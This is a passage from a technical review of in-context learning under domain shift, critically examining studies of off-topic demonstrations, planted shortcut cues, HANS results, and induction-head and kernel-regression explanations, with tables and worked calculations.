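Their strongest fine-tuning results call for some caution. Fine-tuning produces a series of slightly different models as training proceeds, and in several experiments they kept the one that did best on HANS itself. When they chose by accuracy on the source dataset instead, only the largest models did well on HANS. They found that 50 labelled examples from the shifted test were enough to choose well. But someone with 50 such examples could also use them as training data or demonstrations, and would then not need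 examples from another domain.

More recent work comparing models of equal size also gives mixed results. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, on tasks unlike those in their training data. Before their training, the model scored 53.3% with a few demonstrations. When they trained it to write a general rule from the demonstrations and then used that rule to answer the questions, the score rose to 63.0%. MetaICL, an older method that trains a model to learn in context across many tasks, lowered the score to 28.7%. The demonstrations came from the same task as the question, so these scores measure performance on unfamiliar tasks, not the effect of mismatched demonstrations.

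These results don't support a general rule that in-context learning is the more robust method. The early evidence for that rule depended largely on comparing models of different sizes.

### Demonstrations from another domain against none

Demonstrations from another domain often raise accuracy above the zero-shot level. One example is keyphrase generation, in which a model lists the phrases that best describe a text. In *Seeking Rational Demonstrations for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2025) took demonstrations from academic articles and tested the models on news, web pages, medical texts and technical questions. For phrases that appear in the text, GPT-4o's average F1 score rose from 20.4 without demonstrations to 26.5 with them, and Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 4.8 to 20.1.

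GPT-4o's score on its top three phrases rose from 9.9 to 23.1 on technical questions from StackExchange, but only from 26.6 to 27.2 on one set of news articles. The demonstrations may have shown the models what sort of phrase an annotator would choose, which an instruction to list keyphrases doesn't specify, and that knowledge could carry over from computer science to cookery. Zhao and colleagues selected the demonstrations with a search model they had trained partly on unlabelled texts from the test domains, so examples picked at random might help less.

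### Six reasoning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, and also used zero-shot accuracy as the baseline. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, on six benchmarks:

- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren
- ProntoQA, artificial chains of deduction with two possible answers
- ProofWriter, deduction from stated facts and rules
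- FOLIO, logical inference in ordinary language
- Logical Deduction, multiple-choice puzzles
- AR-LSAT, analytical questions from law school admission tests

Every benchmark except AR-LSAT also supplied demonstrations for the others, which makes 25 pairs of source and target. For each test question, one of three methods picked up to four demonstrations from the source. BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Embedding retrieval turns each text into a vector and picks the nearest ones. The third method, ConE, starts from the nearest texts and keeps the set of demonstrations c that makes the question x most predictable to the model, by minimising

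H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

where H(x, c) measures how surprising the model finds the demonstrations and question together, and H(c) how surprising it finds the demonstrations alone.

With embedding retrieval, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level in 13 of the 25 pairs for Gemma 3 4B, 10 for the 12B model, and 5 for the 27B model. The largest gains were on Logical Deduction, where examples from ProofWriter raised the 27B model's accuracy from 77.7% to 90.0%.

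The largest loss occurred in the opposite direction, when models answered ProntoQA questions after seeing demonstrations from Logical Deduction. The table shows the change in each Gemma 3 model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Retrieval method | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | −27.6 | −4.0 | +0.8 |
| Embedding | −2.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| ConE | −3.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The BM25 row is weaker evidence than it seems that larger models escape the harm. The 4B model lost 27.6 points with BM25 but only 2.4 when a different method chose examples from the same benchmark, so most of the BM25 loss depends on which examples it saw. The 27B model already scored 98.4% without demonstrations, so it could not have gained more than 1.6 points.

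The harm from word matching may also be specific to Gemma. On Logical Deduction questions with ProofWriter demonstrations, Gemma 3 4B scored about 20 points lower with BM25 than with embedding retrieval. But in the paper's statistical comparison of the two methods, BM25 is about four points better for this pair of datasets, and the two methods perform almost the same overall. The breakdown by model covers five Llama and Qwen models but no Gemma models.

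Several of the smaller changes are within the noise. The scores for embedding retrieval are the best of four runs, with one, two, three and four demonstrations, while the baseline is a single run. If the four scores varied around the same true accuracy with a standard deviation of two points, the best of them would on average be about two points too high. The baselines also vary. Gemma 3 4B's zero-shot score on the same Logical Deduction questions ranges from 56.3% to 62.7% across rows of the results, so 58.3% counts as a gain of 2.0 points in one row and 58.7% as a loss of 2.3 points in another.

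### A gain over zero-shot can leave a gap

Suppose a model's accuracy is A₀ with no demonstrations, A_T with demonstrations from the test domain and A_S with demonstrations from another domain. Then

(A_S − A₀) + (A_T − A_S) = A_T − A₀

The first term is the gain that Liu and colleagues measure, and the second is the out-of-domain gap. Both can be large if matched demonstrations would have helped even more. Calculating the gap requires A_T.

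The paper's full results include the necessary runs, although the paper does not use them in its argument. For Logical Deduction, these results include scores with demonstrations from Logical Deduction itself. The table gives the best accuracy with one to four demonstrations chosen by embedding retrieval. For the four other sources, it gives the average of their best accuracies.

| Model | No demonstrations | Matched demonstrations | Demonstrations from other benchmarks | Out-of-domain gap |
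|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 to 62.7 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.0 to 74.7 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.7 to 78.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 1.9 |

The 12B model gained about four points from demonstrations taken from other benchmarks, but still scored seven points lower than with matched demonstrations. This gap nearly closed for the 27B model. The scores differ by multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test questions and a standard error of about two points for each matched score, so the differences between the three gaps are uncertain.

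On other targets, matched demonstrations had no advantage. Gemma 3 4B reached 65.2% on FOLIO with FOLIO demonstrations and 66.2% with ProntoQA demonstrations. The 12B model reached 77.0% on FOLIO with FOLIO demonstrations and 77.5% with ProofWriter demonstrations.

On arithmetic, the gap was negative. Gemma 3 27B solved 93.2% of the GSM8K problems with no demonstrations, about 92.3% with four from any of the logic benchmarks, and 80.3% with four from GSM8K itself. The 4B model showed the same pattern, solving 75.4% with matched demonstrations and 83% to 84% with the others. The models may have imitated the short solutions in the GSM8K examples and reasoned less carefully as a result. When a model can already do a task well, demonstrations from the same domain can reduce its accuracy more than demonstrations from another domain.

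### The claim of a size threshold

Liu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from another domain reliably help models above a certain size, which they call the "example absorption threshold". They base this on finding that accuracy tends to rise with the number of demonstrations in models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, but rises unreliably or falls in models with 3 to 7 billion.

For each combination of model and benchmarks, the paper measures how consistently accuracy rose with more demonstrations. This measure correlates only weakly with model size (0.21). Such a correlation is very unlikely to be chance if the results are independent, but size accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.21² ≈ 0.04). The number of answer options in the two benchmarks was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The paper also does not identify a jump at any particular size, which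 a threshold would require.

Some individual results also go against the claim. With FOLIO demonstrations, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, improved on Logical Deduction with every example added, from 41.7% with none to 50.3% with four. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 83.0% with none to 87.0% with one example, then fell to 82.7% with three. On arithmetic, however, four FOLIO demonstrations lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 73.7% to 64.5%. Whether demonstrations from another domain help therefore depends at least as much on the target task as on model size, though the Gemma results suggest that larger models suffer fewer serious losses.

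### The claim of reasoning repair

The paper attributes the gains to "reasoning structure repair". In its main example, Gemma 3 27B skips a necessary step when it answers a puzzle zero-shot. When the prompt contains a demonstration from another benchmark with a similar chain of steps, the model includes the missing step.

Liu and colleagues collected the Logical Deduction questions that the 27B model got wrong without demonstrations and right with them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the questions and their demonstrations into four shapes of reasoning, such as a single chain or two branches that meet. For single-chain questions, they report repair ratios of 53% to 66% with embedding retrieval and 18% to 26% with BM25. They conclude that a demonstration helps when its structure suits the question.

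The analysis probably rests on only about 38 questions, since all the repair ratios quoted in the text are multiples of 1/38. It also leaves out questions that the model got right at first and wrong with demonstrations. Even if the demonstrations taught the model nothing, some answers would change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so counting only the improvements makes such changes look like repairs. The authors describe their notion of repair as heuristic.

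The accuracy figures do not fit the explanation well either. Averaged over the four sources, BM25 raised the 27B model's accuracy on Logical Deduction by 7.9 points, and embedding retrieval raised it by 9.8. The gap should have been much larger if structure were decisive. The model's highest score on these puzzles with examples from another domain, 90.3%, came with arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Those examples might have helped in a more general way, for instance by showing the model how to write out its steps.

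A better test would take all the examples from one benchmark and vary only whether their structure matches the question. Another run could keep the matching examples but put their reasoning steps in the wrong order. If accuracy hardly changed in either case, that would count against the repair explanation.

### Whether the loss shrinks in larger models

The Gemma results suggest that larger models lose less. The genre results seem to contradict this, since GPT-4o lost 21.6 points and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 lost 10.4.

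Part of this contrast comes from how far above guessing each model scored with on-topic demonstrations. GPT-3.5 was 21.2 points above guessing and lost 10.4 points, or 49% of this margin. GPT-4o was 40.4 points above guessing and lost 53% of its margin, so by this measure the two did about equally badly. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 44%, Claude 3 Opus 38% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26%, so more capable models from Anthropic did somewhat better. These figures are not a proper test of scale, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of the models.

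A model that guesses regardless of the demonstrations has no gap, and neither does a model that is always right. The gap can therefore widen as models improve from a low level and narrow as they approach perfect scores. The fine-tuned models in BOSS were mostly in the widening phase. For sentiment and entity recognition, Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on the shifted sets rose by less than a point for each point gained on the source, so better models had larger drops. On adversarial inference questions, accuracy first fell as models improved on ordinary ones, and began to rise only later.

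The two tasks also differ in how much a model needs the demonstrations. A GSM8K problem states what to find, and Gemma 3 27B can solve most of them without help, so a capable model can largely ignore unsuitable demonstrations. The genre prompts don't name the classes, so a model that ignored the demonstrations could only guess. Greater capability may therefore protect a model from poor examples much more when it can work out the task without them. Naming the genres and running the same comparison on several sizes of one model would test this directly.

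None of the studies of other tasks described here varied the domain of the demonstrations for a leading reasoning model such as GPT-5, or for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a few demonstrations on two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. GPT-5 scored 80.3% on the group they call "in-distribution" and 73.7% on the "out-of-distribution" group. These labels refer to the training data for their own method, which was not applied to GPT-5, and each question came with demonstrations of its own task. Qwen3 4B, before any of that training, scored 29.3% on the in-distribution group and 53.3% on the other, so the labels do not predict which group a model will score lower on.

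## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the examples

Experiments that plant a cue in the demonstrations give the most direct evidence that surface features in a prompt can cause errors. The experimenter knows exactly which feature matches the labels, and can pair that feature with a wrong answer in the test. Comparisons between domains leave the cause uncertain, because real texts differ in many ways at once. Most planted-cue experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now old.

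### The paper cited for the explanation

Roussinov and colleagues write that researchers often attribute the loss of accuracy to surface features, but they cite only one source, *Label Words are Anchors* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023). That paper traces how information from the demonstrations travels through a model, and does not plant a misleading cue in them. It mainly studies GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) as they classify sentiment, emotion, news topics and question types.

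A language model processes its prompt in layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the representation of one word draws on the words before it. Wang and colleagues scored the importance of each connection between two words in layer l as

I_l = | Σ_h A_h,l ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,l |

where A_h,l holds the attention weights of one component (a "head") of the layer, L measures the model's error on the task, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A connection scores highly if its weight is large and a small change in it would affect the error a lot. In the early layers, the important connections ran from the text of a demonstration to its label word, such as "Positive". In the later layers, they ran from the label words to the position where the model produces its answer.

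The results of blocking these connections supported this account. Cutting the label words off from the preceding text in the first five layers changed many of the model's answers. Doing so in the last five layers, or blocking connections to randomly chosen words instead, made little difference.

These results do not show what kind of information the label words collect. "This is about a hotel" and "this gives a verdict" could both reach the answer through them. The demonstrations and test texts also came from the same dataset every time, so the paper does not test domain shift. Its error analysis instead covers question types, which GPT2-XL tended to confuse when their label words had similar internal representations.

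The paper therefore describes how a shortcut could work, but gives no evidence that shortcuts cause the loss across domains. Roussinov and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they could not conclusively determine the mechanism.

### Trigger words tied to one label

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* comes much closer to testing the explanation. In its main experiment, each prompt contained four demonstrations, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The experimenters added a cue to the end of every demonstration with one label, say positive. The cue was either a common word, such as "movie", or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test reviews with the other label. A model that follows the cue instead of judging the sentiment will label these negative reviews positive.

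The paper tested two sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and four sizes of OPT (2022). The table gives averages for the OPT models over four datasets, three of reviews and one of offensive posts.

| OPT model | Accuracy without cues (%) | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
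| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Two control runs make this good evidence that the cue caused the losses. Putting the cue only in the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than five points in all but one of 36 cases, and putting it only in the test reviews changed accuracy by less than four points. Large losses occurred only when the cue was in both places, so the models must have learned the link between cue and label from the prompt. Some scores fell far below the accuracy of random guessing. With a single word as the cue, the larger GPT-2 model went from 63.3% to 12.2% on one set of film reviews.

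The paper also concludes that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but its results support this only weakly. With the sentence as the cue, the average loss hardly depends on model size. On product reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model lost the least of the four, 34.6 points against 49 to 59 for the others. The word cue hurt that model most, but the loss did not rise steadily with size across the three smaller ones. The paper reports the same size effect in a second task, finding a film's director or a departure date in a sentence, but the largest OPT model lost less than the smallest in all four comparisons.

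In further runs, the cue lowered accuracy more at the end of a text than at a random position, and more when it was repeated. Adding demonstrations generally reduced the drop in accuracy. In one surprising result, putting the cue in one of eight demonstrations lowered accuracy more than putting it in four.

Writing style also worked as a cue. When the demonstrations with one label were in Biblical or Shakespearean English, accuracy fell on test texts that paired that style with the other label. A style cue is more realistic than an odd sentence added to the end of a review, because style and label often go together in real collections.

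### Demonstrations that fit two rules

A person can easily see that a trigger such as "This is a shortcut." is irrelevant. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied a harder case, in which a user could reasonably intend either of two rules. For example, they labelled eight positive film reviews 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. They then tested on negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews, for which the two rules give opposite answers.

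They ran the experiment in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the basic model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The labels were always 0 and 1, so the prompt gave no hint of the task, much like "Class 1" and "Class 2" in the genre experiments. The researchers also corrected for any preference for one label. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the rule in the first column, and the rest followed the competing rule.

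| Standard rule for the dataset | Competing rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Whether one text follows from another | Source of the texts, such as government documents or fiction | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Whether one text follows from another | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
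| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Toxicity of a comment | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |

The models had no general preference for surface features. Both almost completely ignored length and punctuation, which are very superficial features, in favour of sentiment. The subject and source of a text influenced them much more. Davinci sorted reviews by subject nearly as often as by sentiment, and when the task was to judge whether one text follows from another, it sorted by source nearly nine times in ten. These results support the surface-feature explanation as far as topic is concerned.

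With further training, text-davinci-002 followed the standard rule much more often in most of these tests. Si and colleagues suggest that this training may have included similar tasks. Sentiment is a very common task and genre a less common one, so a model that uses sentiment rather than topic will not necessarily use genre rather than topic.

Changing the demonstrations could also change the preferences. When the researchers replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with texts that fit only the competing rule, the share of answers that followed the review's subject rose from 43.9% to 99.7% for davinci and from 7.6% to 99.3% for text-davinci-002.

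### How one demonstration can change the odds

A small calculation shows why a few unambiguous examples can matter so much. Suppose all the examples in a prompt fit both a topic rule ("travel means Review") and a style rule ("a personal verdict means Review"). Suppose the model starts with 3 to 1 odds in favor of the topic rule, and whichever rule is correct gives the wrong label 10% of the time.

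A travel review that gives a personal verdict fits both rules. Each rule gives its label a probability of 0.9, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds do not change. After fifty such demonstrations, the odds would still be 3 to 1 for topic.

Now add a review of a politician's memoir, labelled Review. It fits the style rule but not the topic rule. The label has a probability of 0.9 under the style rule and 0.1 under the topic rule, so

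odds for style = 1/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 for style. One demonstration has raised the probability of the style rule from 25% to 75%.

More generally, if s demonstrations fit only style, t fit only topic, and each rule has an error rate of e, then

odds for style = starting odds × ((1 − e)/e)^(s − t)

The result depends heavily on the error rate and the starting odds. If the rules are wrong 30% of the time, one demonstration multiplies the odds for style by only 2.3, and topic remains slightly ahead at about 1.3 to 1. If the starting odds are 100 to 1 for topic and the error rate is 10%, style is ahead only after three demonstrations.

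Real models do not always behave like this. Si and colleagues also replaced half the demonstrations with reviews that fit a punctuation rule but not the sentiment rule. Text-davinci-002 followed punctuation in 0.9% of its answers before the change and 2.0% after it. If we read 0.9% as odds of about 110 to 1 against punctuation, eight demonstrations should have multiplied the odds in favour of punctuation by 9⁸, or about 43 million, and the model should have switched completely. Perhaps it could not learn a punctuation rule from examples, or the new examples had the same effect as wrongly labelled reviews.

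The formula also compares only two rules, but many may fit a prompt. In the trigger experiment, the rule "the cue means positive, and otherwise judge the sentiment" fits all eight demonstrations whether one or four contain the cue, so removing the cue from three of them provides no evidence against that rule. This helps explain why a single cue was enough to mislead the models, but not why it did more harm than four.

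### Grammar against word order

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-rule design to grammar. In one task, the model turned statements into questions, such as "The dogs have chased the cat" into "Have the dogs chased the cat?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front produces this question. All the demonstrations fit both rules, but the test used sentences like "The dogs that have eaten haven't slept", where moving the first auxiliary gives an ungrammatical question. In a second task, the model changed past-tense verbs to the present tense and could make each verb agree with either its subject or the nearest noun.

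The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest from 2023, giving them up to eight demonstrations. All but two did well on new sentences that fit both rules. On sentences where the rules led to different answers, the models' accuracy varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which had a lot of computer code in its training data, clearly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code helps because it has nested structures like those of grammar.

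The experimenters' two rules may not explain everything the models did. Many errors came from moving an affirmative verb ("have") when the correct one was negative ("haven't"), so some errors that looked like a word-order shortcut could have come from a preference for affirmative verbs. According to the paper, the task cannot show whether a model failed to represent the grammar or represented it and followed word order anyway.

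The same models were also tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with overlapping words, using eight demonstrations from MNLI and no planted cue. A model that relies on shared words to decide that the second sentence follows from the first will be right on every pair where it does follow and wrong on all the others. The table shows some of the results, in percent, with and without written reasoning about grammar in the demonstrations and answers.

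| Model | Follows, answer only | Does not follow, answer only | Follows, with reasoning | Does not follow, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Without reasoning, most of the models leaned towards the word-overlap rule but did not follow it consistently. GPT-4 still rejected 64% of the misleading pairs. Reasoning made the imbalance worse for four of these six models, so having a model explain itself doesn't guarantee that it will avoid shortcuts. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell to 8% and 9% on the two kinds of pair with reasoning. No overlap rule could produce such low scores on both, so the model probably failed to give usable answers.

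### Concepts in ordinary reviews

The planted cue most like a natural change of topic comes from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They used ordinary reviews and changed only which ones went into the prompt. In restaurant reviews, for instance, the cue could be the concept of food, such as a mention of salsa, burgers or a Thai steak. GPT-3.5 identified the concepts in most of the datasets. On one concept, its labels matched existing human labels 90.4% of the time.

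Each prompt for GPT-3.5 contained eight demonstrations. In a biased prompt, the four that mentioned the concept all had one label, usually positive, and the other four all had the opposite label. In a balanced prompt, the concept was equally common with both labels. To measure reliance on the concept, the researchers calculated

bias = (P_with − P_without) − (N_with − N_without)

where P is accuracy on positive reviews and N is accuracy on negative ones, with or without the concept. If the model links food to a positive label, it will do better on positive reviews that mention food and worse on negative ones, so the bias will be above zero.

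The biased prompt moved this measure in the expected direction for nine of the twelve concepts in the review datasets, but the average shift over all twelve was only about 1.2 points. With some balanced prompts, the bias was already much larger than that. For the concept of style in shoe reviews, it was 11.6 with a balanced prompt and 12.6 with a biased one, so nearly all of it came from something other than the biased prompt.

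Accuracy barely changed on average. It fell from 76.8% with balanced prompts to 76.4% with biased ones on reviews that mentioned the concept, and from 76.4% to 75.6% on the other reviews. The changes for individual concepts varied more. Linking food to positive labels lowered accuracy by 4.5 and 6.5 points in one set of restaurant reviews, but linking service to negative labels in the same set raised it by more than three points. Each figure is an average over only three selections of demonstrations, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

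This result fits poorly with the surface-feature explanation. GPT-3.5 lost less than one point on average when a concept perfectly matched the labels in ordinary text, but it lost 10.4 points on genre when the demonstrations were off-topic. However, the sentiment prompts stated the task ("The sentiment label is") and the genre prompts did not. Stating the task makes food a much less plausible basis for the labels. Repeating the experiment with the sentiment labels replaced by Class 1 and Class 2 could show how much this matters.

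Training on biased data did more harm than putting biased examples in a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on reviews in which a concept always had the same label, accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 79.4% to 74.3%. They suggest that a few examples in a prompt are not enough to form a strong shortcut. But judging by the trigger experiments, a few examples can be enough if the cue is conspicuous and the model is weak.

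### Cues that appear only in the test

One well-known study of shortcuts put misleading features in the test questions rather than in the demonstrations. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that built BOSS) tested eight models on whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers added six kinds of misleading feature to these pairs. The demonstrations, when there were any, were three random examples from an ordinary dataset.

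One feature was a statement such as "and green is not red" added to the end of the second sentence. The addition doesn't change the correct answer, but earlier models had learned to associate negative words with contradiction. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on ordinary pairs to 54.3% on pairs with these additions. The prompt contained no demonstrations, so a shortcut learned from demonstrations can't have caused the drop.

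Part of the drop may have come from making the sentences strange rather than from the negative words. GPT-4 also fell to 67.4% when the researchers inserted phrases like "and red is red" five times, and these phrases have no obvious connection with any label.

The pairs with overlapping words come from HANS. The results on these pairs are more relevant to in-context learning because they show the effect of the three demonstrations.

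| Model | Follows, no demonstrations | Follows, three demonstrations | Does not follow, no demonstrations | Does not follow, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 | 93.3 | 83.8 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 84.4 | 96.2 | 84.7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 66.9 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 3.6 |

Three ordinary demonstrations led LLaMA 2 70B to answer, for nearly every test pair, that the second sentence follows from the first. GPT-3.5 Turbo also shifted toward that answer, while GPT-4 hardly changed. The demonstrations may have led the weaker models to treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. They may also have made the models favour that label regardless of the words, for instance because it happened to be common among the three examples. The two sentences in every test pair share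 most of their words, so both explanations predict the same scores.

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. The three sizes of LLaMA 2 fit this pattern on the misleading HANS pairs when given demonstrations, but without them the largest did best on two of the three kinds of pair. GPT-4, which is presumably far larger, was the most accurate model on most of the misleading pairs.

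Written reasoning generally helped in this study, whereas it often hurt in the one by Mueller and colleagues. GPT-4's accuracy on the pairs with added negative words rose from 49.7% with plain demonstrations to 67.3% when each demonstration included an analysis that GPT-4 had written. Mueller's team instead wrote descriptions of each sentence's grammar by hand, which may have drawn more attention to the words that the two sentences shared.

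### Newer models

The newest models in these planted-cue experiments are GPT-4 and others from 2023. Honda and Oka later tested two models from 2024, giving them eight demonstrations from SNLI, an ordinary set of sentence pairs, and testing them on HANS. GPT-4o scored 88.1% on HANS and 91.0% on SNLI itself, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.9% and 89.8%. Although the designs differ, these results suggest that word overlap misleads these two models much less than it misled most of the models from 2023.

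However, HANS has been public since 2019, and newer models may have seen it in training. GPT-4o scored lower, at 78.3%, on a set of older stress tests, and the similar drop in accuracy on PAWS shows that shared words can still cause errors in other tasks. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o and Llama 4, but the tests cover links between sentence structure and topic that models learn in training, and they don't include reasoning models.

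Researchers could repeat the trigger and two-rule experiments on the reasoning models of 2026 at little expense. These models may well detect an irrelevant sentence at the end of every positive review, so demonstrations that fit two sensible rules would be a harder test.

### From a planted cue to a loss between domains

The trigger experiments show that a cue in the demonstrations can mislead a model, but not that such cues cause the accuracy losses between natural domains. There are reasons to doubt that the two cases are alike.

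A planted cue appears again in the test text, where it points to the wrong label, which is why accuracy could fall as low as 12%. In the genre experiments, the topics of the off-topic demonstrations should rarely come up in the test. A rule such as "religion means Class 1, markets means Class 2" doesn't clearly classify an album review. A model that relied on this rule would have to guess and would score about 50%, or somewhat more if it sometimes used genre. The observed scores of 61% to 76% are compatible with a model that relied on topic and sometimes used genre, but also with an effect of distance alone.

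Planted cues also match the labels perfectly, which natural topics rarely do. If each of ten demonstrations has an independent 80% chance of fitting a topic rule, all ten will fit it in about 11% of prompts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). In the other prompts, at least one demonstration breaks the rule, and the odds calculation shows how much a single exception can matter.

A text has hundreds of surface features, and some of them will match the labels by accident. A feature that occurs at random in half of all texts has a 1 in 512 chance of perfectly separating two classes of five examples each, in one direction or the other. Among 500 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. But these accidental matches should be just as common in on-topic demonstrations, so they cannot by themselves explain why off-topic demonstrations do worse.

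A more direct test, which has not yet been run, would be the genre experiment with off-topic demonstrations that all share one topic. Zhou and colleagues came closest with their balanced and biased prompts, but they tested on reviews from the same source as the demonstrations, so there was no loss of accuracy between domains to explain.

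## Other causes of a loss across domains

A change of domain can lower accuracy even if the demonstrations contain no shortcut. The model may rely mainly on demonstrations that resemble the test text, and the prompt may contain none. It may fail to identify the task from the demonstrations. It may not have learned to do the task in training, or it may have learned a misleading cue there rather than from the prompt. Several of these causes could act together, and they require different remedies.

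### Copying from similar examples

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) propose that one type of attention head, the induction head, accounts for most in-context learning. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

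This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each word's representation a record of the word before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find the word that came after the earlier "cat" and copies it.

Exact copying doesn't help with a new review, because the review appears nowhere else in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest a looser version, in which A* followed by B* makes B more likely after A, as long as A* resembles A and B* resembles B. In a genre prompt, A would be the test text, A* a similar demonstration and B* its label. If no demonstration resembles the test text, this mechanism can't help much.

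One study examined 34 models during training. Induction heads formed early, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence is only correlational. Later papers sometimes omit this limit. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, credits the study with showing in general that removing these heads eliminates most in-context learning.

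The study's score also measures more than learning from labelled examples. It compares how well a model predicts the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, so it includes any benefit from earlier text.

### Prediction as a weighted vote

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, describe the same idea as a vote among the demonstrations:

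ŷ = Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i) / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

Here x is the test text, x_i is a demonstration and y_i is its label, written as 1 or 0. The kernel K measures how similar two texts are, so demonstrations more similar to the test text get more weight. Attention has almost the same form. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives attention's kernel as exp(q·k/√d), where q and k are vectors for the current position and an earlier one, and d is their dimension.

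Suppose a prompt has one review (label 1) and one news item (label 0), and the test text is an album review. With on-topic demonstrations, the similarity scores inside the exponential might be 2 for the review and 1 for the news item. The review then gets e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, of the vote. With off-topic demonstrations, the scores might be 0.2 and 0.1, and the review gets 52% of the vote. If the news item happened to share a phrase with the test text and scored 0.3, the review's share would fall to 48% and the answer would be wrong.

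The demonstrations' weights always add up to one, so distance between domains doesn't reduce their total influence. Subtracting the same amount from the scores of the right and wrong classes would leave the vote unchanged. Distance does harm only if it shrinks the difference between those scores, because chance resemblances can then determine the vote.

Han and colleagues tested this account on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using sentences from film reviews. They averaged the labels of the demonstrations, weighting each by the attention it received from a single head. In the best heads, this average matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the correct label up to 86.4% of the time. The model itself was right 89.6% of the time.

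The match is impressive, but the highest-scoring heads come from a search over every head in the model. It is also unclear what kind of similarity the weights reflect. Earlier layers may have encoded the sentiment of each sentence, in which case the heads would group texts by sentiment whatever their subject. A kernel that compared sentiment would lose little accuracy when the topic changed, while one that compared topics could lose a lot.

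Han and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the account. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, but reordering them can change a model's answers. Models are also more accurate with randomly assigned labels than a vote over those labels would be.

The untested run with off-topic demonstrations that all share one topic would distinguish weighting by resemblance from a topic shortcut. Researchers with an open model could also repeat the label-averaging test on off-topic prompts. If the model weights demonstrations by resemblance, the two classes should receive nearly equal weight on the texts it gets wrong.

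### Theories of attention under a shift

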